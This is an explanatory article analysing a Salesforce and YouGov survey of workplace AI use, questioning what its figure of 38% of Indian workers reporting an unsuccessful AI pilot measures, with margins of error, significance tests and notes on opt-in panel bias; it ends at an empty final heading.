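# The Salesforce survey in which 38% of Indian workers reported an unsuccessful AI pilot

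## What did Salesforce ask, whom did it ask, and what did it report about India?

The Agentic Workplace Study is an international survey about artificial intelligence (AI) in office work. The American software company Salesforce conducted it online with the polling firm YouGov in December 2025 and January 2026, and published results for single countries between May and July 2026. Salesforce published the findings for India on 30 July in a press release, *India Leads in Workplace AI Adoption* (2026). It reported that 38% of the 120 Indian respondents said their organisation had gone through an unsuccessful AI pilot in the last year, compared with 28% across all the countries in the study. It also reported that Indian workers were more likely than those in any other country surveyed to call AI part of their core workflow.

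From the two results together, Salesforce concluded that India's workforce is rejecting "generic AI", meaning tools that have no information about the business or the user's job, rather than AI in general.

### What Salesforce sells, and what a pilot is

Salesforce is best known for customer relationship management software, which companies use to keep records of their customers, including their purchases, complaints and open deals. It now also sells AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of several steps. Salesforce describes Agentforce as its platform for building these agents. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* valued that business at about $1.2 billion a year in August 2026. India is one of the markets where Salesforce is seeking customers. According to Business Today's *Salesforce to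 add 7 Indian languages as enterprise AI adoption gathers pace* (2026), in June 2026 the company launched Hindi support for Agentforce Voice, planned to add seven Indian languages, and was expanding its local infrastructure for regulated sectors such as finance and healthcare.

Salesforce has a commercial stake in the answers. At the end of the India release, it advised business leaders to invest in "enterprise-ready AI agents" and connect them to company data, which is what it sells. Many vendors run honest surveys, but Salesforce decided which results to publish, and outsiders can check only those.

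An AI pilot is a limited trial that an organisation runs before deciding whether to use an AI tool widely. For example, a furniture retailer might give ten of its forty support staff a tool that drafts replies to customers' emails about late deliveries. For three months, the ten correct and send the drafts while their colleagues work as before. A manager then looks at how quickly the ten got through their queue and how many drafts they had to rewrite, and either buys the tool for everybody, extends the trial or drops it. The drafts might be fluent but useless because the tool lacks access to the delivery records or the refund rules. Salesforce calls such information "business context", meaning the company data, rules and history that a tool needs to answer a question about that company.

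The survey counted a pilot as unsuccessful if the respondent judged that it had not worked out, and Salesforce has published no further criterion. Many pilots end without a clear verdict. The staff may like the tool while the manager finds no saving, or a retailer may keep renewing the trial without deciding. Salesforce describes companies that try one thing after another and never reach broad deployment as being in "pilot purgatory".

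### Who answered

Salesforce ran the study with YouGov, a British company that conducts online surveys of people who have signed up to answer them. They questioned over 1,500 desk workers. Salesforce named 13 countries in its India release: Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, Mexico, the United States and Canada. That makes an average of about 115 people per country, so the Indian sample of 120 was about average. The "global" figures cover only these countries, which do not include China or any country in Africa or South America. India's own answers are part of the average with which Salesforce compares India.

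Salesforce's *U.S. Workers Are More Wary of AI Than Their Global Peers* (2026), which presented the American results on 28 May, originally listed Saudi Arabia as a fourteenth country and reported that only 15% of respondents there were AI sceptics. Salesforce later removed Saudi Arabia from the page without giving a reason.

Salesforce may not have updated the global averages when the list of countries changed. It charted the share of sceptics in each of the other 13 countries, and the plain mean of those shares is 38%. Including Saudi Arabia's 15% lowers the mean to 37%, the global figure that Salesforce still printed in the India release. Rounding or unequal sample sizes could also explain a one-point difference, so this is only weak evidence, and the difference barely affects any comparison with India. For core use and unsuccessful pilots, the plain mean of the 13 countries matches the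 published global figure, so each country seems to count about equally, whatever its population.

Salesforce surveyed only desk workers and let respondents classify themselves, defining a desk worker as someone who considers their daily job mainly mental rather than manual or task-based. This excludes farm and factory workers, builders, drivers and most shop staff, who together make up most of India's workforce. It may also exclude some people who work at desks. A clerk who types in invoices all day could fairly call the job task-based, and so could the furniture retailer's support staff, even though support is the sort of work on which companies try AI.

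Respondents also needed at least minimal familiarity with AI, though Salesforce did not say how it established this. The requirement makes sense, because people who have never encountered AI tools can hardly judge a pilot. But it excludes office workers who have nothing to do with AI, so it probably raises every percentage that measures use. The increase would be larger in countries where more office workers have yet to encounter AI, because the survey excludes more of them. The Indian results therefore describe desk workers who already knew something about AI, although Salesforce's headline findings call them "workers in India".

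Salesforce called the survey "double-blind" without explaining the term. Survey firms usually mean that respondents do not know which company is paying for the survey and that the company does not learn who the respondents are. This is useful here because workers who knew that Salesforce was asking might rate AI tools more kindly or more harshly, and workers who thought their employer's supplier could identify them might not report a failed project. Blinding does not prevent bias from how questions are worded or who is invited to answer.

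The company also described its sample as representative "across job roles, industries, and business size", but did not say whether this holds within each country or only for all 1,500 respondents. A sample of 120 people would be hard to make representative in all three respects, and its small size also increases sampling error.

Salesforce published only a short paragraph on method with each release of the Agentic Workplace Study, and neither a questionnaire nor data tables appear to be public. It gave more detail about a separate survey that it also ran with YouGov in December 2025. *New survey finds data gap limits workplace value as AI adoption accelerates* gives the fieldwork dates (4 and 5 December) and the sample (1,207 American adults, 517 of them in work), and states that the figures were weighted to represent all American adults. The two surveys are easy to confuse because they share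 a pollster, a month and an interest in AI tools that lack company data, but this second survey included nobody in India.

### What the respondents had to say

In the absence of a questionnaire, the questions have to be pieced together from the way Salesforce described them in its various releases.

The survey measures adoption by core use, which means the respondent says AI is part of their core workflow. This is a higher bar than daily use. In the American story, Salesforce also counted over 500 workers who use AI as a "consistent or core part" of their workflow, about a third of the whole sample, and reported that 63% of them use it daily. That is at least 315 people, or about a fifth of all respondents. The global share for core use is 11%, about 165 people. Many respondents therefore use AI every day without calling it core to their work, so a low figure for core use does not mean that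 few people use AI daily.

Salesforce asked respondents whether they considered themselves AI sceptics or AI advocates. It has not said whether they could choose neither, so the 51% in India who did not call themselves sceptics may not all be advocates.

Salesforce described the question about pilots in its India release as whether the respondent's organisation had an unsuccessful AI pilot "in the last year", but in its American story as whether respondents have "ever" experienced one. The Indian figure is 38% in both, so both seem to describe the same question, but only the questionnaire could show which description is accurate.

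Respondents who reported an unsuccessful AI tool or pilot then gave reasons. They could evidently choose more than one, since the five percentages Salesforce published for India add up to 153.

### The figures for India

Salesforce reported three headline results for India, each with a global average. The table shows both figures for each result and the gap between them, in percentage points and as a ratio.

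| Share of respondents who | India | Global average | Gap in points | India relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| say AI is part of their core workflow | 16% | 11% | 5 | 45% more likely |
| report an unsuccessful AI pilot | 38% | 28% | 10 | 36% more likely |
| consider themselves AI sceptics | 49% | 37% | 12 | 32% more likely |

In the India release, Salesforce gave core use only as a comparison, saying Indian workers were "45% more likely" than average to report it. The 16% for India and the 11% global average come from dots on a chart in the American story. Salesforce also gave the 11% in the text of its Singapore release, *Singapore workers among world's least AI-sceptical, yet lowest in daily workplace adoption* (2026).

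The 45% figure is a ratio between two shares of workers, while the 38% and 49% figures are themselves shares. In India, 16% of respondents described AI as part of their core workflow, compared with an average of 11% worldwide. Dividing 16 by 11 gives 1.45, so Indian workers were 45% more likely than average to say this, a lead of five percentage points. The ratio sounds bigger because the average is so low. If the shares were 65% in India and 60% worldwide, the lead would still be five points, but Indian workers would be only 8% more likely than average to say so. In a sample of 120, five points is about six respondents. Although India had the highest core use in the study, 84% of its respondents did not describe AI as part of their core workflow.

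In the India release, Salesforce gave unsuccessful pilots and scepticism as plain percentages but core use as a ratio. This makes India's lead in adoption look like the largest of the three differences, when it is the smallest in percentage points. There is no sign that Salesforce meant to mislead, and it had also used a ratio for American sceptics in May (53% against 37%, or "43% more likely").

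India ranked first on core use, just ahead of Italy at 15%, and first on unsuccessful pilots, ahead of Mexico at 36%. Scepticism was higher in the United States, the United Kingdom and France, where the share of sceptics was 53%. India does not fit well with the pattern Salesforce described in May, that more sceptical countries were slightly less likely to have made AI a core part of their work. Salesforce then listed India with Saudi Arabia and Mexico among the optimistic developing countries, although a chart on the same page put Indian sceptics at 49%, well above the average. In the revised text, Salesforce kept only Mexico as the example.

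Among Indian workers whose AI tools or pilots had not worked out, 34% said the results lacked business context (22% globally), 31% said they could not personalise the AI enough for their role or tasks, 31% said its outputs were generic (30% globally), 29% said they had too little training, and 28% said there were too many different tools.

### From the fieldwork to the headlines

The fieldwork ended in January 2026. Salesforce published its American story on 28 May, its Singapore release on 8 July and its India release on 30 July. It presented Americans as wary, Singaporeans as willing but badly served, and Indians as ahead of everyone but disappointed. The rankings in these releases need checking against the data. In the headline of the Singapore release, Salesforce called the country "lowest in daily workplace adoption", based on a core-use figure of 6%, but the figure for the United States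 in the May chart is 4%. Further down in the same release, Salesforce correctly wrote "among the lowest globally".

The Indian press covered the survey at once. Business Today published *India loves AI. So why are so many workplace AI pilots failing?* (2026) on 31 July. Its summary described the 38% as employees who "say their organisation's AI pilot failed", which differs slightly from Salesforce's claim.

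The answers were six to eight months old when Indian readers saw the figures, so no respondent could have been describing a pilot that began in the spring of 2026. Respondents who had the previous twelve months in mind were describing 2025, and Salesforce labelled its charts "Agentic Workplace Study, 2025". If the question was whether they had ever experienced an unsuccessful pilot, some may have been thinking of even older tools.

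## What does the 38% count?

In a sample of 120, 38% is about 46 people. These 46 reported an unsuccessful AI pilot, and readers can easily turn that into a claim about employers or about pilots. Four statements sound much alike:

- 38% of workers report at least one unsuccessful pilot.
- 38% of organisations had an unsuccessful pilot.
- 38% of pilots were unsuccessful.
- 38% of organisations failed with AI.

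Salesforce measured only the share of workers who reported an unsuccessful pilot. The share of organisations that had one could be quite different, because a large employer counts as one organisation but has many workers who might answer a survey. Suppose one company has 900 desk workers, nine others have 100 each, and only the large one had an unsuccessful pilot. Half of all the workers could then report one, although it happened at 10% of the companies. The actual share of organisations is probably lower than 38% too, since large companies can afford more pilots than small ones.

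Saying that an organisation "failed with AI" is a much stronger claim than saying it had an unsuccessful pilot. A company that tried four tools, dropped one and rolled out the other three could still have staff among the 38%. ANI's *AI Rollback* (2026) reports that the vendor CambrianEdge.ai found 18% of organisations had rolled back or abandoned AI initiatives. This is consistent with Salesforce's higher figure, because CambrianEdge.ai counted organisations rather than workers, and abandoning an initiative is a bigger step than ending one trial.

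Business Today reported that 38% of employees say "their organisation's AI pilot failed", which still counts workers but suggests that each organisation ran one pilot. If every organisation had run one pilot, and every worker knew its outcome, 38% would be close to a failure rate. Business Today went further in the article's headline, asking why so many pilots are failing. Salesforce had encouraged this reading by writing in its India release that India has "the highest incidence of unsuccessful AI pilots", which could be taken to mean that pilots fail more often there than anywhere else.

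The Singapore results went through the same change. There, 31% of workers had experienced an unsuccessful pilot. Techgoondu's *Singapore workers open to AI but lag in workplace adoption* (2026) kept this meaning, reporting "unsuccessful AI pilots experienced by 31 per cent" of workers. Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore Workers Less Skeptical Of AI But Slow to Adopt It* (2026) instead reported that "many early deployments failed to meet expectations". Salesforce itself blamed "flawed corporate rollouts" in the subheading of its Singapore release, although a rollout normally follows a successful pilot.

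This kind of confusion is common in writing about AI projects. Summarising a well-known MIT report on its blog, Salesforce wrote that 95% of enterprises were getting zero return from generative AI, and in the next sentence that only 5% of pilots were showing value. The first figure is a share of companies and the second a share of pilots, even though they add up to 100%. In *95% Companies Failing with AI?*, Bordoloi (2025) complained that everybody had misread the MIT report.

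### Why a higher incidence can go with a lower failure rate

The 38% measures incidence, the share of all respondents who reported at least one unsuccessful pilot, whereas a failure rate is the share of pilots that fail. Converting one to the other would require knowing how many respondents worked for an organisation that ran any pilots and how many pilots each organisation ran, neither of which Salesforce has published.

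Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 80% of the Indian respondents worked for organisations that had run a pilot, compared with 50% of respondents across the whole study. Among people whose organisation had run one, the share reporting a failure would be 38/80, or 47.5%, in India and 28/50, or 56%, in the whole study. Indian workers in this group would be less likely than average to report a failure, even though the share of all respondents reporting one is higher in India (38% compared with 28%).

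If pilots are common enough in India, workers whose organisations ran one would be less likely than average to report a failure. India's 38% is 1.36 times the 28% average, so Indian respondents would have to be at least 36% more likely than average to work somewhere that had run a pilot. If the average were 50%, the Indian share would need to exceed 68%. This is plausible, since India has the highest core use in the study, but core use is a poor guide to how many organisations run pilots because a worker can rely on AI every day without any formal trial.

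Other surveys do not establish what the Indian share was. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Adoption Grows in India, but Workforce Readiness Still Lags* (2026) reports a study by the consultancy Aon, in which 43% of organisations in India had deployed AI and another 20% were piloting it. If every organisation that deployed AI had piloted it first, 63% would have run a pilot. *91% Indian Firms Pilot Workplace AI, But Scaling Remains Tough* covers a survey about office and property management, in which 91% of firms were running pilots. Dividing Salesforce's 38% by 63% and by 91% gives 60% and 42%. Neither result is a usable estimate, because the calculation divides a share of workers by a share of firms. But the gap between them shows how much the answer depends on a number that Salesforce did not publish.

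A low incidence is just as hard to interpret. On Salesforce's chart, workers were least likely to report an unsuccessful pilot in Italy, at 13%, and the United Kingdom, at 19%. Yet core use is almost twice as high in Italy as in the United Kingdom, where it is 8%. Italian companies may have run good pilots while British companies ran few, or Italians may have adopted AI without many pilots. The incidence figures are consistent with both explanations.

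Salesforce has treated reports of unsuccessful pilots as both a good sign and a bad one. When 26% of Americans reported an unsuccessful pilot, slightly below average, Salesforce suggested that "maybe they're not failing enough", meaning that they had not tried often enough. When 31% of Singaporeans reported one, slightly above average, it concluded that their employers' pilots were poor. Either explanation could be right, but the percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

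### How the number of pilots changes the figure

An organisation that runs more pilots has more chances to see one fail. If each pilot has a probability *q* of failing, it has a probability 1 − *q* of succeeding. If the outcomes are independent, so that one failure does not make another more or less likely, the probability that all *k* pilots succeed is (1 − *q*)^*k*. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

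1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If each pilot independently has a 20% chance of failing, the share of organisations with at least one failed pilot is 20% after one pilot, 36% after two and 49% after three. The share more than doubles even though the failure rate per pilot stays the same.

The formula can also be solved for the failure rate. The right-hand columns of this table show the rate that would produce India's 38% and the global 28% if every respondent's organisation had run the same number of pilots and every respondent knew the outcome of each one.

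| Pilots per organisation | Chance of at least one failure if 20% of pilots fail | Failure rate that would produce 38% | Failure rate that would produce 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 38% | 28% |
| 2 | 36% | 21% | 15% |
| 3 | 49% | 15% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 9% | 6% |

If Indian organisations had each run two pilots and organisations elsewhere only one, a larger share of workers would report an unsuccessful pilot in India with a failure rate of 21% than elsewhere with a failure rate of 28%. If only 38% of respondents worked somewhere that had run a pilot, and each of those organisations had run just one, all of the pilots must have failed. The 38% is also compatible with a failure rate of a few per cent, if each organisation had run many pilots.

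Real pilots are not independent. Two pilots at the same company may depend on the same messy customer records or overstretched IT department, so if one fails, the other is more likely to fail too. If all of a company's pilots succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one failure would stay at 20% however many it ran. Most companies are presumably somewhere between that extreme and full independence, so incidence still rises with the number of pilots, but more slowly than in the table.

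### What workers know about their employer's pilots

The calculations so far assume that respondents know what happened. At the furniture retailer, the ten support staff who try the drafting tool know a good deal about it. The other thirty may have heard complaints, and someone in accounts may not know about the trial. If the retailer drops the tool, an accountant who reports no unsuccessful pilot answers honestly but is wrong about the organisation. This lowers the reported incidence, probably by more in large companies, where people see a smaller share of what goes on.

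The ten who used the tool may also disagree. One had to rewrite most of the drafts and thinks the pilot failed, while another, who writes slowly, was glad of the help. Their manager may consider the three-month pilot a success in one sense, because it prevented a bad purchase. These colleagues could therefore have given Salesforce different answers about the same pilot.

Standards may also differ between countries. Salesforce suggested that India has many AI sceptics because greater exposure to AI is "creating higher expectations for relevance, trust and usability". If so, Indian workers might call a pilot unsuccessful that workers elsewhere would call acceptable, and India's figure would be higher even if its pilots were just as good.

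Respondents may not have had only pilots in mind. Salesforce described those who gave reasons as workers whose "AI tools or pilots" did not work out, which could include someone who tried a chatbot alone and gave up on it. Salesforce's *AI is Widespread in Australian Workplaces But Fragmentation is Holding Back Impact* attributes a very similar list of reasons to Australians "still developing trust and confidence in their AI usage", a description that does not mention pilots. The question behind the 38% may have been narrower than the one about reasons, but the published descriptions do not make this clear.

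Workers are still worth asking, because they see things that executives may miss. Support staff know how many drafts they rewrote and whether their colleagues quietly went back to typing replies themselves. A director may see only the number of licences in use and a progress report from the manager who chose the tool and has a reason to call it a success. Workers also know about tools their employer has no record of. In a separate survey of Australians in May 2026, Salesforce found that 56% of those who used AI at work used tools their employer had not provided or approved. But staff have biases too, and someone who fears being replaced by a tool may be quick to call it useless.

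How far workers' answers can be trusted depends on what they are asked. ANI's *AI adoption gap in Indian enterprises* (2026) reports that the software company Workday found over a third of Indian employees lose more than seven hours a week moving information between disconnected systems. Employees can at least estimate this from their own working week. Workday also found that 32% believe AI is deeply embedded in their company's core systems, which many employees have no way of checking. Salesforce's question about pilots falls between the two, because workers who took part in a pilot can judge it from experience, while everyone else depends on what they have heard.

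### "In the last year" or "ever"

The question in Salesforce's India release is limited to one year, while the one in its American story says "ever", so they differ first in the length of time they cover. Companies have more opportunities to run a failed pilot in three years than in one, so "ever" should produce a higher percentage even if nothing else changes. Suppose workers had the same independent chance of encountering an unsuccessful pilot in each of the three years before the survey, roughly the period since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That chance would need to be about 15% a year to reach 38% over three years. If the 38% did cover all three years, Indian readers relying on the India release would think failures were about two and a half times as common in the last year as they were.

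The answer may also depend on which employer the question covers. A respondent who saw a pilot fail in a previous job and moved to a new company in 2025 should answer yes if asked whether they had ever experienced one, but no if asked about their present organisation in the last year. In an industry where people often change jobs, one failed pilot could be reported by people now working for several employers. A worker who knows of a failed pilot in another department might say that the organisation experienced it but not that they did personally.

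The question's wording would also affect how to interpret a repeat of the survey. If it asked whether workers had ever experienced an unsuccessful pilot, the figure would tend to rise even if pilots were improving, because anyone who had experienced one would still count the next year. A figure covering only the last year could fall. Without knowing the wording, readers couldn't tell whether a rise from 38% to 45% meant that pilots were getting worse.

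"Ever" seems somewhat more likely to be right. Salesforce kept the word when it revised the American story, and both the chart there and the Singapore release refer to workers who "have experienced" unsuccessful pilots, with no time limit. Only the India release has the one-year limit and makes the organisation the subject. But these are all press paraphrases, and the India team may have worked from the questionnaire. Until Salesforce publishes the questionnaire, the safest reading is that 38% of Indian respondents reported an unsuccessful pilot over an uncertain period.

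### Questions that would have given a failure rate

The survey would have been much more useful if Salesforce had also asked, "Has your organisation run any AI pilots in the last twelve months?" Salesforce could then have reported the share of workers who saw a failure among those whose organisation had run a pilot. That comparison reversed the ranking in the invented example. The share would still not have been a failure rate for pilots, because some organisations run several.

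To estimate how often AI pilots fail, Salesforce could have asked workers about one they knew well: "Think of the most recent completed AI pilot you took part in. Did your organisation adopt the tool more widely, drop it, or leave the matter undecided?" Each participant would then report the outcome of one pilot, and nobody would have to guess about other departments. The result would be a share of pilots, although it would give more weight to large pilots, which have more participants, and to recent ones.

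The better people to ask would be the managers responsible for AI, one per organisation, with a fixed period and a stated criterion:

1. How many AI pilots did your organisation finish in 2025?
2. After how many of them did it adopt the tool more widely?
3. After how many did it drop the tool?
4. How many ended without a decision?

Dividing the total number of dropped tools by the total number of finished pilots across organisations would give a failure rate. If 100 companies each finished three pilots and together dropped 60 of the 300 tools, the failure rate would be 20%, but as many as 60 companies could report an unsuccessful pilot.

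## How precise are figures based on 120 people?

Even as a measure of what workers report, the 38% is only an estimate. Salesforce questioned 120 people to learn about all Indian desk workers who know something about AI, and another 120 would probably have given a somewhat different figure. The margin of error is the range around a survey figure that allows for this element of chance. At the usual 95% confidence, it is

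1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share of respondents who gave an answer and *n* is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, a typical distance between the result of a random sample and the true figure. The multiplier is 1.96 because about 95% of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth.

For the 38%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.38 × 0.62, or 0.2356. Dividing by 120 gives 0.00196, and the square root of that is 0.0443, or 4.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 8.7 points. The 38%, which represents about 46 people, is therefore compatible with a true share between 29% and 47%. The global average of 28% is just outside that range.

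The result for core use is weaker. The 16% is about 19 people, with a margin of error of 6.6 points, so the range runs from 9% to 23% and includes the global average of 11%. The "45% more likely" in Salesforce's release could be anything from about 15% less likely to twice as likely, even if the 11% were exact. For scepticism, the 49% is about 59 people, with a margin of 8.9 points, so the global 37% is outside the range.

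Because *n* is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many respondents. Larger Indian samples are available. YouGov's *India Generational Omnibus* offers surveys of 500 Indians from a single generation, which would bring the margin on 38% down to 4.3 points. According to NDTV's *Yougov Survey*, a study by YouGov and the online training company Udemy covered 1,126 Indian workers, enough for a margin of 2.8 points. Salesforce instead spread a little over 1,500 interviews across many countries, which is a reasonable way to estimate a global average (the 28% has a margin of about 2.3 points) but a poor way to rank the countries.

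### How many people gave reasons

If YouGov asked only the 46 or so people who reported an unsuccessful pilot about the reasons, the 34% who said the results lacked business context are about 16 people. The margin of error is then 14 points, giving a range of 20% to 48%, which includes the global figure of 22%.

Salesforce called lack of business context "the top reason AI pilots fall short" in India, but only about three more people chose it than chose the fifth reason, too many different tools (28%, or about 13 people). Salesforce has not published how many people chose both, but a gap of three people would not be statistically significant whatever the overlap. The ranking would have the strongest support if three people chose business context without choosing too many tools and nobody did the reverse. Even then, if the two reasons were equally common, chance would put all three people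 on the same side a quarter of the time, just as three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

More than 46 people may have given reasons, since Salesforce's phrase "AI tools or pilots" could cover tools tried outside any pilot. The percentages also fit badly with a group of 46. Fifteen out of 46 is 33% and sixteen is 35%, so no whole number of people gives 34%, and none gives the published 31% or 29% either. The smallest group that could produce all five Indian percentages is 58 people. With 58 people, the margin of error on the 34% would be 12 points, and four people would separate the first reason from the fifth.

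Weighting could also explain the odd percentages. Survey firms often count some respondents as slightly more than one person and others as slightly less, to make a sample resemble a population. A weighted percentage may therefore not match a whole number of people. In its Singapore release, Salesforce attributed the reasons to the workers "who have experienced unsuccessful AI pilots", which suggests the percentages are based on the smaller group. Whichever group was used, the Indian ranking of reasons depends on a few people's answers.

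### The figures for all 13 countries

Salesforce printed only a few of the national figures, but it plotted all 13 countries on two charts in its American story. The charts' code gives each dot's position as a percentage of the chart's width or height. The horizontal axis for unsuccessful pilots runs from 10% to 40%, so a dot at position *x* represents (10 + 0.30*x*)%. India's dot is at 93.33, which gives 38%. The vertical axis for core use runs from 0% to 20%, so a dot at height *y* represents (0.20*y*)%, and India's height of 80 gives 16%. The results match the figures Salesforce printed elsewhere, including 31% and 6% for Singapore and 9% core use for Australia.

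The ranges in the table are 95% margins of error. They assume 120 respondents in every country, because Salesforce has published the sample size only for India.

| Country | Unsuccessful pilot | Range | Core use | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 38% | 29–47% | 16% | 9–23% |
| Mexico | 36% | 27–45% | 13% | 7–19% |
| Japan | 34% | 26–42% | 14% | 8–20% |
| Netherlands | 33% | 25–41% | 10% | 5–15% |
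| Singapore | 31% | 23–39% | 6% | 2–10% |
| Spain | 30% | 22–38% | 11% | 5–17% |
| Australia | 29% | 21–37% | 9% | 4–14% |
| Germany | 29% | 21–37% | 13% | 7–19% |
| United States | 26% | 18–34% | 4% | 0–8% |
| France | 24% | 16–32% | 9% | 4–14% |
| Canada | 23% | 15–31% | 11% | 5–17% |
| United Kingdom | 19% | 12–26% | 8% | 3–13% |
| Italy | 13% | 7–19% | 15% | 9–21% |

India's lead over Mexico on unsuccessful pilots amounts to about three people, and its lead over Italy on core use amounts to one. Salesforce would have needed about 20,000 respondents in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 16% and 15%.

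### Is India really first?

India might still stand out from the other countries as a group. The usual test divides the difference between two shares by its standard error. If the true shares were equal, the result, called *z*, would fall beyond 1.96 in either direction only 5% of the time.

In India, 46 of 120 respondents (38.3%) reported an unsuccessful pilot, compared with an average of 27.3% in the other 12 countries. The difference is 11.1 points before rounding, with a standard error of 4.6 points, so *z* is about 2.4 and India passes this test. On core use, the difference is 5.6 points, with a standard error of 3.4, so *z* is about 1.6 and India does not pass. A common variant of the formula gives 2.6 and 1.9, which changes neither result. For scepticism, *z* is about 2.5.

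But this test is designed for a country chosen in advance. One of the 13 countries had to come first, and whichever did would look unusual. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 5% threshold by 13. The threshold becomes 0.4%, which requires a *z* of about 2.9, and India falls short of that on all three measures.

Chance alone can put the highest of 13 countries' results well above the true share. If the true share of workers reporting an unsuccessful pilot were 28% in every country, with 120 respondents in each, the highest result would average about 35% and would reach India's 38% roughly one time in ten. If the true share for core use were the same everywhere, the highest result would typically be between 15% and 16%, and India had 16%.

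The correction may be too strict for the more modest claim that India is above average. Salesforce's Indian office would presumably have published Indian results wherever the country ranked, so India was in a sense chosen in advance. If so, the single test is fair, and the survey gives some evidence that Indian desk workers report unsuccessful pilots more often than average. It gives much less support to the claim that India ranks first, because only three people separate India from Mexico.

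Some countries do differ. A chi-squared test compares the spread of all 13 national results with the spread that chance would produce. If the true shares for unsuccessful pilots were identical, the probability of at least this much variation would be below 0.1%. Italy contributes the most to the variation. Its 13% is so far below the rest that it passes even the corrected test, with a *z* of nearly 5. Italy's low share of unsuccessful pilots is therefore the clearest national finding in the pilot data, though Salesforce did not headline it.

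For core use, the same test gives a probability of about 10%, so all 13 countries could have the same true share, though the test doesn't show that they do. Tested individually, India's leads over the United States (16% against 4%) and Singapore are statistically significant, but its leads over the other ten countries are not.

### Errors that a margin does not include

All these calculations assume a random sample, in which every desk worker had a known chance of selection. But YouGov says that anyone can join its opt-in panel and that it chooses which members to invite to each survey. It can choose them to match a population in age or region, but people who join survey panels may differ from people who don't in other ways. For a survey about AI, an obvious risk is that they are more comfortable with technology.

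The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism also uses YouGov for its annual survey of news audiences, most recently in January and February 2026, just after the Salesforce fieldwork. Its *Methodology* warns that "it is not possible to compute a conventional 'margin of error'" for samples of this kind. The margins given here for the Salesforce figures therefore show what the uncertainty would be if the sample were random. The real uncertainty is probably larger, by an unknown amount.

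Pew Research Center (2023), in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, compared three opt-in samples with three panels recruited by random sampling. In 2021, researchers put the same questions to almost 30,000 American adults across the six samples, then checked the answers against high-quality government data on 28 subjects, such as health, work and voting. The opt-in samples' average error was twice that of the panels. Each sample had a target of 5,000 people, so chance explains little of this difference.

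Langer Research (2026) reviewed the research and concluded, citing eight studies, that statistical adjustments such as weighting do not consistently make opt-in surveys more accurate. Salesforce has not said whether YouGov weighted the Agentic Workplace Study. If it did, the margins of error would be a little wider, because unequal weights make a sample behave like a smaller one. For example, if 120 weighted respondents carried as much information as 90 unweighted ones, the margin on the 38% would rise from 8.7 to 10 points.

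Some people who answer opt-in surveys are not trying to answer truthfully. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analysed a November 2024 survey of 11,114 American adults with four trap questions. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, 6% said they used a social media platform that does not exist, and 18% failed at least one trap question. Seven per cent answered "yes" to at least ten of 15 other yes/no questions, many about uncommon experiences, compared with 1% to 2% on randomly recruited panels in an earlier study.

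People who say yes to everything would inflate the share reporting an unsuccessful AI pilot. If 7% of the Indian sample, or about eight people, had answered this way, 38 of the remaining 112 would have reported an unsuccessful pilot, which is 34% rather than 38%. If the same eight had also claimed core use, excluding them would lower that share from 16% to 10%. The 7% is only an illustration, because nobody has published the rate for the Salesforce survey. Similar respondents in other countries would have raised the global average too, so India's lead would be affected only if they were more common in India.

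Fraudulent respondents have affected YouGov's own results. In its 2024 British survey for the Bible Society, 12% of people said they attended church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018, with a marked rise among the young. YouGov later found that it had not used some of its anti-fraud measures properly, and that fraudulent respondents had made "a few points difference to the key result". Pew Research Center reports that another survey, British Social Attitudes, found no such rise: 6% of adults under 35 were Christian churchgoers in 2024, compared with 8% in 2018. The Bible Society withdrew its study in March 2026.

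A few points would be enough to remove India's lead on core use. YouGov explained that fraud does more damage in hard-to-reach groups, because its panel has fewer genuine members from them and fraudsters target the groups they expect to get the most surveys and rewards. It said it has since strengthened its checks and that under 1% of its British panellists now fail them, but it gave no figure for India. The British case shows that a much larger survey by the same firm could be wrong by about as much as the difference in Salesforce's headline, though it is not evidence that the Indian sample contained fraudulent respondents.

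### Which Indians a YouGov panel reaches

The Reuters Institute is particularly cautious about its Indian results. It states in its methodology that they represent younger English speakers, not the national population, because an online survey cannot reach other groups representatively. Respondents in India could choose Hindi, but the vast majority took the survey in English. An earlier country profile, the Reuters Institute's *India* (2025), describes the sample as "more educated, English-speaking, urban". YouGov similarly refers to urban Indians in the title of *How is AI changing the way urban Indians search for information?* (2026), which is based on a survey of over 1,000 Indian adults.

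This matters less for a survey of desk workers than for one of all Indians, since desk workers are more likely to live in cities and speak English. But many Indians do office work in Hindi, Tamil or Marathi, at small firms and in government offices in smaller towns. If the panel includes few of them, the Salesforce sample will lean towards large English-speaking companies in technology, finance and consulting, where AI pilots are probably more common. Salesforce has not said which languages Indians could take the survey in.

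Using the same pollster everywhere makes the countries more comparable, but the samples are still not equivalent. Over 95% of people in Northern and Western Europe are typically online, compared with 70% in India, so the Reuters Institute advises caution in comparing countries. A panel can draw on almost the whole office workforce in the Netherlands but may draw on a more privileged part of it in India. This difference could explain some of India's lead in core use, and a larger sample from the same panel would not correct for it.

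### What "representative" can mean

To make the sample "representative across job roles, industries, and business size", as Salesforce described it, YouGov might have sorted workers into five job levels, eight industries and four sizes of business. That makes 160 combinations for 120 Indian workers, so at least 40 would have been empty. The sample could not have represented, say, junior staff at small banks separately from senior staff at large ones.

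YouGov could have matched each characteristic separately. If a quarter of Indian desk workers were in information technology, it could have included 30 of them among the 120, and done the same for job levels and company sizes. This would have prevented a badly lopsided sample, but results for each industry would still have been unreliable, because the margin of error on a figure of 50% is 25 points for a group of 15 people.

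Matching also requires population figures to match against. National statistics count workers by occupation and industry, but no census records whether people consider their job mainly mental or are familiar with AI. In its Australian release, Salesforce described two surveys. It said the results of one, a survey of 1,293 Australian adults, had been weighted by age, gender and region to official population estimates. For the other, the Agentic Workplace Study, it repeated the sentence about job roles, industries and business size without naming any population figures. The claim may mean only that YouGov included a good mix of people in each country.

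### Saudi Arabia and the global average

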